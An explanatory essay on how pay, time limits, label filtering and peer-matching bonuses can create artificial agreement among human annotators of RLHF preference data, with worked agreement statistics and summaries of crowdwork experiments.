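# How pay, time limits and task design create artificial agreement among data annotators

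## What annotator agreement measures and when it is artificial

Data annotation is the work of labelling examples so that a machine learning system can learn from them. For chatbots built on large language models, much of this work is comparison: a person, called an annotator, reads a request and two answers that a model wrote, and records which answer is better. That record is a preference label, and a collection of these labels used to train or test a model is a preference dataset. Nobody can look up the right answer to a question like "which of these condolence letters is kinder?", so the companies that buy and sell preference labels tend to judge the labels by how often annotators agree.

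Annotators may agree because they judge alike or because of how a company pays, times, selects and instructs them. In the second case, their agreement is weak evidence of what they value. The usual agreement statistics do not distinguish between the two cases.

### From a vendor contract to a reward model

A developer that wants preference labels usually buys them from a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert puts a typical contract at about half a million dollars. The labels arrive in batches, and the developer discards much of the early ones while it and the vendor work out what they want. They also agree on detailed instructions for each task, which outsiders almost never see. One exception is the set that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, though it is no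 longer at its original location.

The design of the annotation interface affects the data. An early interface for Anthropic's Claude models had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer. Other interfaces allow ties. Most developers reduce each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer before training, whatever the scale.

The training method that uses these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first trains a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and produces a single number, $r$. The standard formula, which goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952, makes the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

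$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

The finished model therefore depends on how many annotators agree, as well as on which answer wins. Suppose six annotators in ten would choose A. If the dataset keeps all ten labels, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4, a mild preference. If it keeps only the majority's choice, every remaining label for that pair favours A, and the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. In practice, other data and limits on training will hold the gap down, but the labels no longer record that four people disagreed.

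### Why buyers count agreement

Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Buyers can check arithmetic labels against the correct sums, but for judgments about tone or tact they can only compare annotators with each other.

A respectable argument for relying on annotator agreement comes from content analysis, a branch of social science in which trained observers sort newspaper articles, speeches and similar material into categories. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that the more independent observers agree, the safer it is to assume that different observers would have produced the same data. They require the observers to work separately under common instructions, on a roughly random sample of the material, and to be the kind of people one could find elsewhere.

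The argument is usually blunter in the market for preference labels. *Sourcing RLHF Preference Data That Works* (2025), a guide from the data vendor OpenTrain, warns that a reward model trained on inconsistent labels learns the wrong objective, and the company's *RLHF and Preference Data* advertises raters who maintain agreement of 92% or more. *Supervision Engineering* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the university course COSI 230B, makes a stronger claim that where no correct answer exists, agreement "measures shared values, not accuracy". But labels can also match for reasons other than shared values.

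### Percentage agreement and the correction for chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance, and how many do depends on the task. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests. Two annotators labeling at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

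Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. For each category, the share of items that one annotator put there is multiplied by the share that the other put there, and $P_e$ is the sum of these products. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

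Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two. It counts the matching pairs of labels on each item and estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It allows missing labels and any number of annotators, and on a graded scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which can change the result a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the points were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories.

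*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores from different measures are not always comparable. It recommends reporting a confidence interval and the pattern of disagreements along with the score.

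Correcting for chance can also produce a low kappa when annotators agree on almost every item. In a check on the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. This doesn't mean the annotators did badly, because there were too few rejections to show whether they could agree on which pairs to reject.

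### The longer answer

Kappa has a less familiar limitation, which matters more for preference labels. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is longer. Both choose the longer answer in 83 pairs and the shorter one in 3. They disagree on the other 14, each choosing the longer answer in 7. Their observed agreement is 86%.

Coding each label as "longer" or "shorter" gives a chance agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because each annotator chose the longer answer 90 times and the shorter one 10 times. Coding the same labels by screen position, as "left" or "right", gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 if the interface shuffles the answers so that each annotator ends up choosing the left one 50 times.

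| Coding of the labels | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Left or right | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The same people made the same choices in both rows, yet a buyer who applied the rule of thumb would reject the labels in one row and accept them in the other. Kappa corrects only for habits that appear in the label categories themselves, such as a preference for the left side. When labels are coded by position and the longer answer is on the left half the time, kappa doesn't correct for a preference for long answers. In the extreme case, two annotators who read nothing and always chose the longer answer would have a position-coded kappa of 1.

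A shortcut is a cheap cue, such as length, that an annotator uses in place of judging the answer. Chance correction may not reveal a shortcut that annotators share. Coding by length doesn't prove that they used one either, because the longer answers may really have been better in most of these pairs. But the example does show how easily a reward model could learn to favor longer answers. A model that scored only length would match each annotator's labels 90% of the time, more often than the annotators matched each other.

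### Reliability is not validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but Artstein and Poesio stress that it cannot guarantee validity, since two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James notes that oversimplified or biased annotation guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. James adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons", though James's review cites an earlier study for this and does not test it.

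One partial check is to measure self-agreement, which is how often an annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Self-agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that some preferences are unstable.

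Self-agreement also limits how often annotators who judge independently can agree with each other. Suppose one annotator chooses answer A with probability $p$ each time the same pair of answers comes up, and another does so with probability $q$. If they choose independently, their chance of agreeing with each other is their average self-agreement minus $(p - q)^2$, so it can equal that average when $p = q$ but never exceed it. If annotators match each other noticeably more often than they match themselves, on the same items and under the same conditions, something other than their separate judgments is raising agreement, possibly copying or the removal of labels that did not fit. Passing this check does not show that agreement is genuine, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will also be very consistent.

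Annotators can also each be self-consistent while interpreting the same term differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". If each kept to their own reading, repeat tests would not reveal the difference, and the dataset would mix answers to two different questions.

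### When agreement is artificial

Artificial consensus is agreement that would disappear if pay, time, selection or task design changed while the annotators' views stayed the same. Almost any agreement would disappear if conditions became bad enough, so the comparison should be with conditions in which annotators have time to read both answers, gain nothing by choosing one over the other, and can report what they think. Agreement that would remain under those conditions is real.

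Three things can raise agreement, and they need separate treatment.

Annotators who share a view agree more often when they make fewer mistakes. If two of them each record that view wrongly 20% of the time, they agree on 68% of items. If each is wrong only 5% of the time, they agree on about 90%. This increase is genuine because the labels more accurately reflect what the annotators think. But reducing mistakes barely raises agreement on contested items, which careful people with different values label differently. If opinion on an item divides 60 to 40, two randomly chosen annotators agree 51% of the time when each makes mistakes 20% of the time, and 52% when they make none. More careful work therefore cannot explain very high agreement on contested items.

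Annotators who all use the same shortcut, such as judging by length or confident wording, will agree even where their considered views differ. This agreement is artificial even though no one has hidden or deleted anything. If annotators have the time and a reason to read properly, their labels begin to reflect their views again.

Agreement can be artificial because annotators may not report their minority views, or because someone removes the views they do report. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, finds that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of their honest opinion to avoid losing money. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, leaves out the 15% of its samples on which annotators reached no consensus.

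Removing labels that disagree can create agreement even when annotators answer at random. If five annotators each flip a coin between two answers and the buyer keeps the three labels that agree best, the retained labels will agree perfectly on every item, because at least three of the five must match. Correcting for chance agreement makes no difference. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, kept the three most similar of up to five annotations, and its vendor also reviewed the work and removed annotators who often disagreed. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Helpfulness was scored on a five-point scale, so selection did not guarantee a match as it does with coin flips. Some of the increase surely came from catching careless work, but the two kappas alone are not enough to determine how much.

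Training also makes agreement hard to interpret. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on fast video generation, five professional annotators went through rounds of calibration until their agreement stabilised, and the researchers then computed the final kappa. Calibration may have cleared up misreadings of the scale, but it may also have taught annotators to set their own taste aside.

Dissent can also disappear when a developer combines labels that annotators gave freely. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted two or more answers, and a rule that keeps a single winner would discard all but one of them. On a question about Malaysia's independence, both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable, depending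 on whether one means the Federation of Malaya or the larger country formed later. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptances at that rate would give two or more majority winners on about 80% of prompts. The study shows how much approval a single-winner rule discards, but it is weaker evidence that the discarded answers reflect distinct sets of values.

The definition also assumes that annotators have views to hold fixed, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The team found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. Another 14 seemed to reflect opinions formed on the spot. The team selected these cases for their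 inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common such ratings are in general. Still, when an annotator has no view, any agreement beyond chance has to come from the conditions of the work or from a common cue.

Annotators may agree more because they make fewer mistakes or because they take the same shortcut. When a task has a correct answer, an experimenter can often tell which by checking whether accuracy rises along with agreement. Preference labels have no correct answer to check against, so the closest substitute is to change one condition, such as the pay or the time limit, for randomly chosen annotators and see which labels differ.

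## How the amount and form of pay affect agreement

Researchers have varied pay in experiments since the early years of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small sums. Nearly all of these experiments used tasks with a correct answer and measured accuracy, so they show how pay affects effort, but we can only infer its effect on agreement. The main exception is an experiment on emotion labels, which measured agreement directly.

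### What each form of pay rewards

Annotators paid by the hour lose no money by spending another minute on a pair of answers, but those on a piece rate, which is a fixed payment per finished task, lose what they could have earned in that minute on the next pair. If a comparison pays 10 cents and takes a minute to do properly, careful work earns $6 an hour, while glancing at each pair for 20 seconds earns $18.

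An accuracy bonus is an extra payment for passing a check, so it gives annotators a reason to be careful if care makes them more likely to pass. With preference labels, however, the buyer has to decide what counts as accurate, for instance by collecting answers from its own staff. The bonus then rewards annotators for matching those answers.

In practice, hourly pay and piece rates overlap. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, describe the flat rate as the most popular scheme, in which buyers estimate how long a task takes and set a payment per task to reach a target hourly wage. The estimates can be far off. In one case they cite, the buyer paid 168% more than the workers' actual average time would have required, and in another the buyer paid 16% less than the minimum it intended. To the annotator, a flat rate per task is a piece rate, even if the buyer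 thinks of it as an hourly wage. James notes that it leaves slow or careful annotators with very low effective wages and encourages speed over accuracy.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, put the worker's choice into a formula. With the letters changed slightly, a worker picks the quality of work $x$ that maximizes

$$U(x) = w \cdot P(\text{base} \mid x) + b \cdot P(\text{bonus} \mid x) - c(x)$$

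where $w$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus, and $c(x)$ is what it costs the worker to produce work of that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about getting paid. If there is no bonus and the base payment is certain, only the cost matters, and the worker does whatever is least burdensome. That need not be the worst possible work, since some people dislike doing a job badly.

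The base payment is rarely certain. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which costs the worker the payment and damages their approval rating, so a flat payment acts partly like a performance bonus. When annotators label preferences and expect the buyer to judge them by how often they agree with others, they have a reason to choose the answer they think others will choose, even if their contract has no term about agreement.

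### How less effort can raise agreement

Whether careless work raises or lowers agreement depends on what annotators do when they aren't judging. A simple model illustrates this, with invented numbers. Two answers differ in length, and a share $q$ of people would prefer the longer one if they read both carefully. An annotator judges carefully with probability $e$, for effort. Otherwise the annotator picks the longer answer with probability $h$, which is 0.5 for random guessing and close to 1 for a habit of choosing length. The overall probability of picking the longer answer is

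$$p = eq + (1 - e)h$$

and two annotators who work independently agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side depends only on how far $p$ is from one half. Less effort moves $p$ away from $q$ and towards $h$, so it raises agreement whenever $p$ ends up further from one half than $q$ is.

Take a contested pair with $q = 0.6$. At full effort, two annotators agree 52% of the time. If each judges half the time and guesses otherwise, agreement slips to 50.5%. If each judges half the time and otherwise follows a shared shortcut, with $h = 0.95$, agreement rises to 65%. Other pairs behave differently:

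| Share who would prefer the longer answer | Full effort | Half effort, rest guessing | Half effort, rest choosing length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.60 | 0.905 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The shortcut that creates agreement on the contested pair greatly reduces it where nearly everyone would prefer the shorter answer. When 40% of careful annotators would prefer the longer answer, the shortcut reverses the majority preference. Half-effort annotators then pick the longer answer 67.5% of the time, and they agree with each other more often than careful annotators do.

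A dataset contains pairs of all these kinds, so higher agreement on some can offset lower agreement on others. A buyer who cuts pay and sees average agreement hold steady can't conclude that the labels are the same as before.

In this model, pay affects agreement mainly through $e$. The value of $h$ probably depends more on the task than on pay, since annotators can share a shortcut only if the task has an obvious one. The model also assumes that all annotators have the same habit, but real annotators' habits will differ. If half of them chose long answers when hurried and half chose short ones, the habits would cancel out and agreement would be about the same as with guessing.

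### The amount of pay

In the best-known experiment on the amount of pay, Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers $0.01, $0.05 or $0.10 for each set of images they put in order. The researchers advertised every task at $0.01 and paid the rest as a bonus so that the higher rates would not attract different people, according to Vaughan's 2018 survey *Making Better Use of the Crowd*. Higher pay led workers to do more sets but did not make them more accurate.

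Mason and Watts suspected that the pay offered had shaped what workers thought was fair. When asked afterwards, workers paid one cent said on average that the task was worth five, those paid five said eight, and those paid ten said thirteen. Every group felt underpaid by three or four cents, so the better-paid workers may have felt no more obliged than the others to try hard. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the quality of people's work was more closely related to how much they enjoyed word puzzles than to their pay.

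Workers who were already doing badly turned in more work when they were paid more, according to Watts's account in the Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. If the same is true of preference labeling, higher pay could change how much each annotator contributes to a dataset without changing how any of them judge. The innovation agency Nesta describes an experiment on labeling disaster information in which higher pay did not always bring more or better work and sometimes reduced accuracy.

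Ho and colleagues found the opposite when they asked 1,000 workers to proofread articles into which they had inserted 20 typos. The base payment was $0.50, and a randomly chosen third of the workers also got an unconditional extra dollar. Among workers with no guarantee that the buyer would accept their work, the extra dollar led them to find 1.3 more typos on average. Workers without the bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when told that finding just one would secure the base payment. Fear of rejection apparently explained some of their effort, as the formula predicts.

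Vaughan offers two ways to reconcile these results. Effort improves proofreading, while some of the tasks in the earlier studies were easy enough to do well without much effort. The differences in pay in those studies may also have been too small to notice. One earlier study that found no effect on quality compared payments of $0.02, $0.10 and $0.50 for up to half an hour's work.

Changing workers' pay may affect their work more than the amount they are paid. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) gave workers two tasks in a row, each with a bonus of 4 to 32 cents for good performance. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size affected neither quality nor effort. For workers looking for five differences between two pictures, cutting the bonus from 32 cents to 4 worsened the change in score from the first task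 to the second by 0.76 differences, compared with keeping it at 32. Raising it from 4 cents to 32 improved the change by 0.30 differences, compared with keeping it at 4, and workers spent about a minute and a half longer looking. A vendor that cuts its rate midway through a project might therefore get less effort than one that paid the lower rate from the start, though these experiments did not involve preference labeling.

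All of these studies measured accuracy, output or time. In the terms of the model, they say something about $e$ and nothing about $h$.

### Hourly pay against piece rates

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues varied the form of pay while holding hourly earnings roughly constant. Workers drew boxes around dips in graphs of a star's brightness over time that might show a planet passing in front of the star. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so they knew where those dips were, but small ones were easy to confuse with noise. They randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per minute, per graph or per box, with no penalty for mistakes.

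| Payment | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 per minute | $4.80 | 34.7 | 1.35 | 0.713 | 0.497 |
| $0.0331 per graph | $5.58 | 21.4 | 1.38 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| $0.0197 per box | $4.80 | 28.0 | 1.90 | 0.635 | 0.485 |

Precision is the share of boxes that contained a real dip, and recall is the share of real dips that a worker boxed. Workers paid per minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph, and had higher precision and recall. On the hardest graphs, the per-graph group had by far the lowest recall. This is good evidence that paying per item reduces effort even when people earn about the same.

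The differences in accuracy were still modest. Workers could have clicked through a graph every five seconds, the minimum the researchers allowed, but most didn't. Many who stopped early said they were worried about the quality of their work, some because they feared it would be rejected and others because they didn't want to submit bad data. Theories in which annotators do the least they can get away with would have predicted much worse results.

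Paying per box led workers to draw about 40% more boxes than paying per minute did. Mao and colleagues suggest that people may "see" more dips when each one pays, without being consciously dishonest. A payment rule can therefore push everyone's judgment in the same direction, as a shared shortcut does in the model. Something similar could happen on a preference task if some labels take longer to enter than others. If choosing "both answers are bad" opens a comment box, an annotator on a piece rate loses money by choosing it, and the label may become rare for reasons unrelated to the answers. The planet experiment doesn't show whether a shared push of this kind increases agreement, because Mao and colleagues compared workers' boxes with the true dips and not with each other.

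### Accuracy bonuses

Ho and colleagues also tested a bonus that workers had to earn. Proofreaders who could get an extra dollar for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found did as well as those who got the dollar unconditionally, and cost less, at an average of $0.97 each against $1.50. A threshold of 25% also seemed to help, but a threshold of 100% did not, perhaps because some workers gave up on it. A five-cent bonus had no benefit, which may explain the weak results for bonuses in Shaw, Horton and Chen's *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). The bonus in that study was only three cents on top of 30 cents, and the best results came from tying pay to other workers' answers.

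Bonuses also made workers better at deciding whether two pictures were identical. They had little or no effect on copying out handwriting, where workers already got about 95% of the words right, or on transcribing accented speech, where workers got about 75% right and had room to improve. Ho and colleagues think the difference is whether a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that more effort produces better work. In proofreading, workers who spent longer found more typos, with 0.42 more for each extra minute. In transcription, workers who spent longer did no better, presumably because extra time didn't help them make out unclear words. The researchers advise buyers to run a small pilot at fixed pay and check whether slower workers do better.

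That pilot is hard to run on preference labels because there is no accuracy to plot against time. A buyer could plot agreement instead, but more careful work barely raises agreement on contested items. The buyer would wrongly conclude that effort makes no difference, even though it determines whether the labels record anyone's opinion. Parts of a comparison, such as checking each answer for factual mistakes, probably do resemble proofreading, and a bonus could increase genuine agreement on those parts.

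An accuracy bonus also works only if annotators know what the buyer means by accurate. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to label whether building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. One group got a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Another got full rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, and a third got an incomplete version that left out the handrail requirement. Half of the annotators could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

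Accuracy was 85.6% with full rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made annotators slower, at 3.1 seconds per photograph compared with 2.5 without it. Within each set of instructions, it significantly improved accuracy only for annotators with full rules, who reached about 87%. This makes sense because the correct answers came from a researcher who had labeled the photographs using the full rules. Annotators who hadn't read that a ramp needed handrails couldn't learn this by looking at the photograph for longer.

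On a question of value, the buyer's own preference takes the place of the handrail. Suppose a vendor offers a bonus for "correct" choices between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and supplies a rule that gentle answers win. The bonus should make labels follow the rule more closely, and so increase agreement, without changing anybody's taste. Laux and colleagues defend their rules on the ground that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, but acknowledge that rules can be harmful where pluralism is valuable.

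They did not report how often their annotators agreed, and accuracy is a poor guide to agreement. With two possible labels and annotators who work independently, an average accuracy of 75% implies that two annotators agree at least 62.5% of the time, but shared mistakes could raise agreement to 100%. Annotators with vague instructions could therefore be less accurate than those with full rules but agree just as often, for instance if they all judged ramps without handrails to be accessible.

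More recent work has refined the bonus, which still depends on a standard of correctness. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyzes a contract that pays annotators a base salary, plus a bonus if their estimated performance on questions with known answers passes a statistical test. If a known answer is really one side of a dispute, annotators on that side will tend to earn more.

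### Incentives and subjective labels

*Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu, 2016) comes closest to measuring how an incentive affects agreement on a matter of judgment. The researchers asked 1,135 workers on Mechanical Turk to pick the main emotion behind each of ten tweets, from 20 emotions plus "none" and "other". Every worker got $0.50 and could earn a $0.10 bonus, but the researchers randomly varied how they described what would earn the bonus. In one version, it was for answers that "demonstrate an additional effort". In others, it was for answers that experts found accurate, that professors approved, or that agreed with those of other workers. Two more versions adapted a rule from game theory that rewards surprisingly common answers.

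Each worker saw either easy tweets, with an explicit emotion, or difficult ones that were sarcastic or confusing or contained negated emotional words. Agreement was the share of other workers who had given a tweet the same label. The wording made no significant difference to agreement on the easy tweets ($p = 0.183$) but a clear difference on the difficult ones ($p < 10^{-7}$). Agreement was highest with the version that asked for answers that were novel and also agreed with other workers', and lowest with the appeal to effort.

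The wording of a ten-cent payment can therefore change agreement on hard subjective items, even when the items and the amount stay the same. The reason for the extra agreement is less certain. Workers who were thinking about their peers may have read the sarcastic tweets more carefully and understood them better. They may also have set aside their own reading and guessed what most people would say. The researchers reported higher "correctness" under the best wording than under the appeal to effort, but they derived the correct answers from workers' most common labels, so the higher score could reflect understanding, conformity or both. Workers' own reports of how hard they had thought did not differ between the versions.

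The difficult tweets also only partly resemble contested items. An annotator can be wrong about what the author of a sarcastic tweet felt, but two people can disagree about which answer is kinder without either misreading anything.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) gives a reason not to distrust labels just because they were made quickly. In this observational study, three annotators judged the sentiment of tweets, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Yet the times were nearly identical for tweets on which all three annotators agreed, only two agreed or none agreed. The study did not vary pay, and people may speed up through practice as well as through carelessness. Each annotator also began to give the same label in longer runs, which could reflect habit or the order of the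 tweets.

Comparing existing datasets is unlikely to fill the gap, because researchers document pay so unevenly. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with help from AI, a neighboring field that recruits from the same platforms. Of these, 47 described both a base payment and a bonus, but most papers that stated a rate did not explain how it was chosen. James recommends reporting payment and timing alongside agreement statistics, which would at least let readers check whether agreement varies with pay and timing.

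### Does low pay cause false consensus?

Low pay can cause false consensus only if it reduces effort and annotators who make less effort fall back on the same shortcut. The evidence that low pay reduces effort is mixed. Mason and Watts found that pay had no effect on quality, Ho and colleagues found an effect on proofreading, and Yin and colleagues found that cutting pay had an effect but its level did not. The evidence that the form of pay matters is stronger, because Mao and colleagues found that workers on a piece rate were faster and less accurate than workers paid by time, at similar earnings. A well-paid piece rate may therefore carry a greater risk of false consensus than a modest hourly wage.

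None of these experiments tested whether hurried annotators settle on the same shortcut when they compare two model answers. The per-box payment suggests that pay can bias many people's judgments in the same direction, but it rewarded that bias directly. The emotion experiment did measure agreement, but it didn't vary the amount of pay. Agreement there was lowest with the appeal to effort, perhaps because effort brings out real differences, or perhaps because workers ignored a vague request.

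The general claim that pay creates artificial agreement is therefore unproven. For tasks with a correct answer, the opposite is often likely, because annotators who try less make more scattered mistakes and so agree less. The claim is most plausible when annotators are paid a piece rate to judge contested items, the answers are long, and they can judge by an obvious cue such as length.

Researchers could test whether paying per comparison makes annotators guess or choose the longer answer. They could first have careful, unhurried readers compare pairs of answers, then group the pairs by whether those readers were divided, favored the longer answer or favored the shorter one. Other annotators could then be randomly assigned to be paid per minute or per comparison, with similar hourly earnings. If paying per comparison makes people guess, it should lower agreement in all three groups. If it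 makes them choose the longer answer, it should raise agreement where the careful readers were divided and lower it where they strongly favored the shorter answer.

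## Paying annotators to match one another

An accuracy bonus needs a standard of correctness, which preference labels don't have. The cheapest substitute is another annotator's label. Under a payment rule called output agreement, a company pays an annotator for giving the same label as a peer who judged the same item. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) traces the rule to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, which showed two players the same image and rewarded them when their descriptions matched.

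Amazon Mechanical Turk applies the same idea to paid work. Its *HIT Review Policies* describes a setting that finds the majority answer among several workers and can automatically approve the work that matched it. In an example from its *Review Policy Use Cases*, the system sends a question about product categories to a third worker if the first two disagree, and automatically approves or rejects the work. Workers aren't paid for rejected work, so this is in effect output agreement in which a worker's whole fee depends on matching the others.

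Output agreement could create artificial consensus even among careful annotators, because it directly rewards the statistic that buyers treat as a sign of quality.

### The incentive to follow the majority

Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B after reading both, and the company pays each of them a bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer. If everyone is honest, two annotators agree on this pair with probability

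$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

Someone who prefers B and knows how opinion is split will match an honest peer 70% of the time by reporting A and 30% of the time by reporting B, so misreporting more than doubles the expected bonus. If half of the people who prefer B do this, 85% of the labels favor A and agreement rises to 74.5%. Those who still report B now match only 15% of the time, which gives them a stronger reason to switch. Once they have all switched, agreement is 100%, although nobody's view has changed.

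A bonus for matching the majority strengthens the incentive. If the company compares each label with the majority of three honest peers, someone who prefers B wins the bonus 78% of the time by reporting A. With nine peers, this rises to 90%. The annotator doesn't need to know the exact split and only has to suspect that most people like the longer or politer answer.

### When honesty pays

Honesty is an equilibrium if no annotator can expect to earn more by misreporting while everyone else is honest. With two possible labels, output agreement strictly rewards honesty when both of these hold:

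$$P(\text{peer prefers A} \mid \text{I prefer A}) > \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad P(\text{peer prefers B} \mid \text{I prefer B}) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Whichever view annotators hold, they have to believe that a peer is more likely to share it than to hold the other one. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such beliefs "self-dominating". They are reasonable for two people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same time, but they often don't hold for opinions. Someone who is unhappy with a highly rated product may conclude that they got a bad one and still believe that most buyers are satisfied.

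Whether annotators do best by reporting honestly depends on what they know about each other's preferences. Someone who prefers B but has no idea how opinion divides, and treats every split as equally likely, should take their own preference as evidence that B is popular. Bayes' rule gives a two-thirds chance that a peer also prefers B, so reporting B is more likely to produce a match. But suppose their beliefs carry the weight of ten earlier observations, seven of A and three of B. Adding their own preference makes it four out of eleven for B, or 36%, so A becomes the better report. Experience on a project, or feedback on how often their labels match, could therefore make people with minority tastes less honest.

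Lehmann mentions the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that most others share their opinion. The effect can keep annotators honest when they are paid to match one another, because an annotator who prefers B and wrongly thinks that most others do too has no reason to misreport.

Output agreement can discourage people from using what they know, even on questions with a correct answer. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because a random partner probably won't know the species. An annotator who spots a subtle medical error in one of two answers has the same reason to ignore it.

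The two inequalities also assume that peers are honest. Suppose people who prefer B think that 60% of honest peers agree with them, but a fraction $f$ of the workforce always reports A. Reporting B then matches with probability $0.6(1-f)$, and reporting A with probability $f + 0.4(1-f)$. Once $f$ passes just one sixth, people who prefer B earn more by reporting A than by answering honestly.

Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, prove that this problem arises not only with bonuses but also when companies use agreement to decide which workers are well informed and worth employing. In their example, teaching assistants expect to be judged by whether their grades match. If each suspects that the others favor neat handwriting or long words, each has a reason to favor them too.

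The proof compares workers who all report the truth with workers who all report a shared prejudice that happens to produce the same pattern of labels. A method that uses only the labels can't distinguish the two groups, so it must either rate the prejudiced workers as reliable or rate the honest ones as unreliable. Adding a small set of trusted labels solves this problem, which is one reason companies use gold questions, but no such labels exist for contested items.

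### Output agreement as a reward for effort

Output agreement does have an advantage over flat pay, which is that it can reward people for doing the work. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, analyze yes-or-no questions with a correct answer, such as whether a picture of cells shows cancer. A worker who makes an effort is right with probability $P_H$, and one who doesn't is right with the lower probability $P_L$. If everyone else makes an effort, making one too raises a worker's chance of matching a peer by

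$$(2P_H - 1)(P_H - P_L)$$

If effort raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, for example, the chance of a match rises from 58% to 82%. The worker will make the effort if 24% of the bonus is worth more than the trouble. Liu and Chen find that comparing each worker with the majority of a large enough group, rather than with one peer, gets the same effort for less money. They acknowledge that workers could earn even more by colluding on an answer unrelated to the question.

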